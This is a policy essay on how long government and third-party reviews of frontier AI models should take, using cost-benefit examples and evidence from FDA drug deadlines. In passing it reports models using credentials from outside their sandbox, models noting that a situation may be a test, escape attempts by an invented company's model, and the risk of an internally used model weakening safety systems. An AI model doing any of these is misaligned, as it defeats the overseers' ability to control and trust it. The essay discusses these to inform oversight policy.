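Frontier developers now replace their models in less time than most reviews take. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, 2026 and replaced it on November 18 with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, as Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September (according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*) and Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September, then GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 on November 17.

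| Review | How long it took, or may take |
|---|---|
| US government tests that delayed GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable 5 | 13 and 19 days |
| Government access under the June executive order | Up to 30 days |
| METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report | About 10 weeks |
| The review of DeepMind's scheming case by Barrett and colleagues | Three months |
| The FDA's target for most new drugs | 10 months |
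| Restarting the cracked reactor at Hunterston | More than two years |

Anthropic and OpenAI now each release a major model about every two or three months. A ten-week review that started on release day would end at about the time the next model came out.

A long review does not necessarily put the public further behind with each release. If every model waits 30 days and reviewers can work on several at once, people get each model 30 days late and the time between releases stays the same. Google's four models came about 16 days apart, so reviewers would have been working on about two at any time. If they could review only one at a time, the four reviews would have taken 120 days and the delay would have grown with each release. The number of reviewers therefore matters at least as much as the length of each review.

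A month's delay hurts a developer more when its rivals don't have to wait. By mid-November, Anthropic's and Google's newest models had overtaken September's GPT-6 Astra on some measures, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI reportedly rushed out GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*.

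### What a month's delay has to buy

Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $20 million a day, or $600 million total. If the model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw and reviewers would find such a flaw half the time, the review has a 2.5% chance of catching one. The review is worth its cost if catching a flaw avoids more than $24 billion of harm ($600 million ÷ 0.025). These figures are invented, and changing them can change the threshold a lot.

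| Review | Cost | Chance of catching a flaw | Harm each catch must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, finds half of flaws | $600 million | 2.5% | $24 billion |
| 10 days, still finds half | $200 million | 2.5% | $8 billion |
| 10 days, finds a fifth | $200 million | 1% | $20 billion |
| 30 days, finds a tenth | $600 million | 0.5% | $120 billion |

Reviewers probably find the most obvious flaws early, so the later days of a review should be weighed separately against their own cost. Suppose ten days would find 40% of flaws and thirty days would find 50%. The first ten days are then worth their cost if catching a flaw prevents at least $10 billion of harm. The other twenty cost $400 million and raise the chance of catching a flaw by only half a percentage point, so they are worth it only if the harm prevented is above $80 billion. If the harm is between those two amounts, a regulator could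 be right to require ten days but wrong to require thirty.

The $20 million should cover only what the new model adds, because customers keep using the old one while they wait. The improvement can still be large. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Delay can also cause harm. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). While such a model waits, attackers have longer to find the same bugs. Giving defenders early access would reduce that harm without opening the model to everyone.

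Dollars are a reasonable measure of damage to a bank's computers and, uncomfortably, of deaths on an ordinary scale. At $10 million for each death prevented, a little less than American agencies use, $24 billion equals 2,400 lives. The method fails for harm that nobody could compensate, such as human extinction, because any review would then seem worthwhile, however slow or poor.

A government could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of such a catastrophe. Suppose the limit is 0.25%, the figure Ryan Greenblatt suggested for a company's total risk, and the flaw in the example would certainly lead to catastrophe. A review that finds half of flaws cuts the risk from 5% to 2.5%, which is still ten times too high. Meeting the limit would take a review that finds 95% of such flaws, or five independent teams that each find half. Under this rule the daily cost of delay no longer affects the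 decision. If no review, however long, can find enough flaws, the developer has to change the model or withhold it.

### Models a developer can take back

The calculation includes only the harm the flaw would cause before someone found it anyway and stopped the harm. Most leading models run on computers owned by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can switch them off. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

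Suppose a flaw does $500 million of damage a day. If the developer learns of it after 20 days and withdraws the model, the damage is $10 billion, which is too little to justify the 30-day review. A ten-day review would be justified if it still found half of flaws. But if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can keep running a copy. If the damage continues for 200 days, until defenders have adapted, it reaches $100 billion, and the 30-day review is worth four times its cost.

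Open review usually comes after release. Outsiders can't read a safety case until the developer publishes it, and few developers want to describe an unreleased model to their rivals. Critics also need the finished model to repeat the tests.

Late criticism can still help when the developer controls the model. It can lead to a withdrawal or a repair, as Amazon's report on Fable 5 did once the government took it up. It can also discourage the developer from widening access, such as from its research staff to the whole company. The same criticism applies to later models if the developer reuses the argument. For example, the counterexamples Barrett's team used against DeepMind's claim about expert stealth would apply equally to a safety case for Gemini 4 that repeated the claim.

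Even so, after a developer withdraws a model, a user who has learned from it how to make a weapon still has that knowledge, and a thief who has copied the weights can keep using them. Customers may also have built their businesses on the model, which makes the developer slower to switch it off.

Criticism of an open-weight model has to come before release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open model gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the model in August. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them, because users can strip the safeguards from weights they control. A safety case for an open model has to hold for such altered versions too.

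A developer can get some open review without a long wait by hosting the model first. It could publish the safety case, let critics test the model through its own service for a month or two, and then release the weights. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so the delay would affect them less. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months and let researchers study the smaller ones before it published the largest.

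### What deadlines did to drug review

Drug regulation has the best evidence on what happens when a government tries to speed up approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees to review their drugs, and the agency promises to decide 90% of applications within six months for drugs that could be a major advance and within ten months, originally twelve, for the rest. The average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–1992 to less than 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001.

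Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life because the law got drugs to them sooner by speeding up review. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years, assuming that the law caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm at no more than $16.6 billion. The 56,000-year limit counts only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

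In 2008, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had severe safety problems, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials added that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five serious warnings but said others were missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226. That is about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the result.

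*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that after the six-month deadline took effect, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in month six as in month four. Among 337 drugs, those approved within two months of a deadline had about three times the odds of a serious new warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspected that the last steps of review suffered most, such as writing the label and planning how to manage known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they had corrected the data and allowed for other explanations. Nardinelli had defended the FDA's figures in 2008, when he was an economist at the agency.

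Other evidence does not depend on Carpenter's data. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those rushes later had more serious side effects, including deaths. Mary Olson of Tulane University studied 310 drugs and found that a ten-month reduction in review time was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions in the first two years, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary of her study by AHRQ, a US government agency. She stressed that this had to be weighed against the drugs' benefits.

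Faster review could well have benefited patients overall, even if decisions made in the final weeks harmed some of them. The law also brought in fees, which paid for many more reviewers. Staff at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A government that copied the deadline without adding staff should expect more rushed decisions and less of the benefit. Governments could also let reviewers pause the deadline when a developer is slow to answer, so they don't have to settle the hardest questions in the last few days.

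The case for faster drug approval probably doesn't apply to AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, whereas a customer waiting for Gemini 4 Neon could use Gemini 4 Argon. Also, a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while the worst AI accidents would harm people who never used the model.

### Doing the work sooner, or only once

Reviewers can shorten the wait without doing less work if they start before the model is finished. The FDA has done this since 2012 for drugs that show early signs of being a major advance. Its scientists advise the company on how to design its trials, but the evidence still has to meet the usual standard, as NBER's *Speeding the Development and Approval of Breakthrough Drugs* (2023) explains. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that the programme cut clinical development time by 23% and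 left the drugs' later safety record unchanged. The programme shortened the companies' trials, not the agency's review, so the comparison with AI is loose. In the invented example, reviewers who did 20 of their 30 days' work during training would delay release by ten days, and the threshold would fall from $24 billion to $8 billion.

Early review also provides evidence that late tests can't. Remarks that a situation might be a test were more common from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training and on records of how its staff used the models. Reviewers who arrive just before release have to take much of that evidence on trust. But reviewers who have advised a developer for months may find it harder to reject the result.

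Reusing parts of earlier safety cases can also save time. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for common kinds of argument, such as showing that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which developers draw standard arguments from a shared library and reviewers check only whether the conditions for using them hold. Reviewers couldn't do this with DeepMind's case because it cited no such arguments.

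Methods carry over between models better than results do. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released five months after Mythos 5, in 3.1%. Results can also get worse, as the British institute found with its simulated network. Reusing methods can spread mistakes. If Larch, the invented company, put its faulty multiplication of two linked risks into a template, every later case would repeat the error until a reviewer noticed.

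A developer can also keep its safety case up to date instead of writing a new one for each model. Lee and colleagues propose software that ties each claim to live measurements and keeps every version. Larch, for instance, claimed that its model would attempt to escape at most five times in six months. If the logs recorded three attempts in the first month, the same rate would give 18 in six months. With Larch's figures for its safeguards, the risk would be 18 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1.8%, above the 1% limit. Larch would know this after one month rather than six. The software would still not detect the link between the two safeguards, because it tracks only what Larch thought to measure.

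If a regulator has approved a safety case, someone must decide which updates need new approval. Since late 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, which lets the maker carry out those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could agree in advance that a developer may shorten a model's answers but not give it new tools. Some changes would be hard to classify. Anthropic adjusted Fable's safeguards in version 5.2 so that they blocked about 55% fewer requests, and says they are as robust as before. A regulator would probably want to test that claim before treating the change as routine.

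The most radical way to shorten review is to approve the developer instead of each model. The FDA tried this with nine makers of health software, including Apple and Samsung, in a pilot that began in 2017. It hoped to assess how well each company built and monitored its products, then review individual products more lightly. In 2022 it concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a program. Google already applies a narrower version to itself. If a model stays below Google's alert threshold for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests are below it too. At a pace of four models in seven weeks, one round could cover several releases. But a good process doesn't guarantee a safe model, and Google's assumption fails if an ability jumps between rounds.

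### Models that only staff use

A review before public release doesn't stop a developer from using the model itself, so a 30-day wait gives the company 30 more days as the model's only user. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model used internally could weaken the company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and leave a vulnerability that its successor could exploit. Withdrawing the first model would not fix that vulnerability.

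Assessing the whole company covers internal deployment most naturally, because the same monitoring and access rules apply before and after release. Keeping a safety case up to date may work better for internal use than for external use, since the developer can see everything its own staff do with the model. Review during training helps only if it finishes before staff get access to the model, or if the reviewer can delay that access. Templates save time on an internal safety case, but only if the developer has to write one.

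Waiting sets a company back more when it also can't use the new model for its own research. If the 60 to 90 day wait that Dario Amodei has floated covered internal use, Anthropic's researchers would always be about one model behind, because its recent models have come out about that far apart. If each model made research 20% faster than the last, a 60-day wait would lose the company about 12 days of progress. If each model doubled the speed, it would lose 60 days. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use, but most of its duties would start only 18 months after passage. A developer releasing a major model every two months would have released about nine by then.
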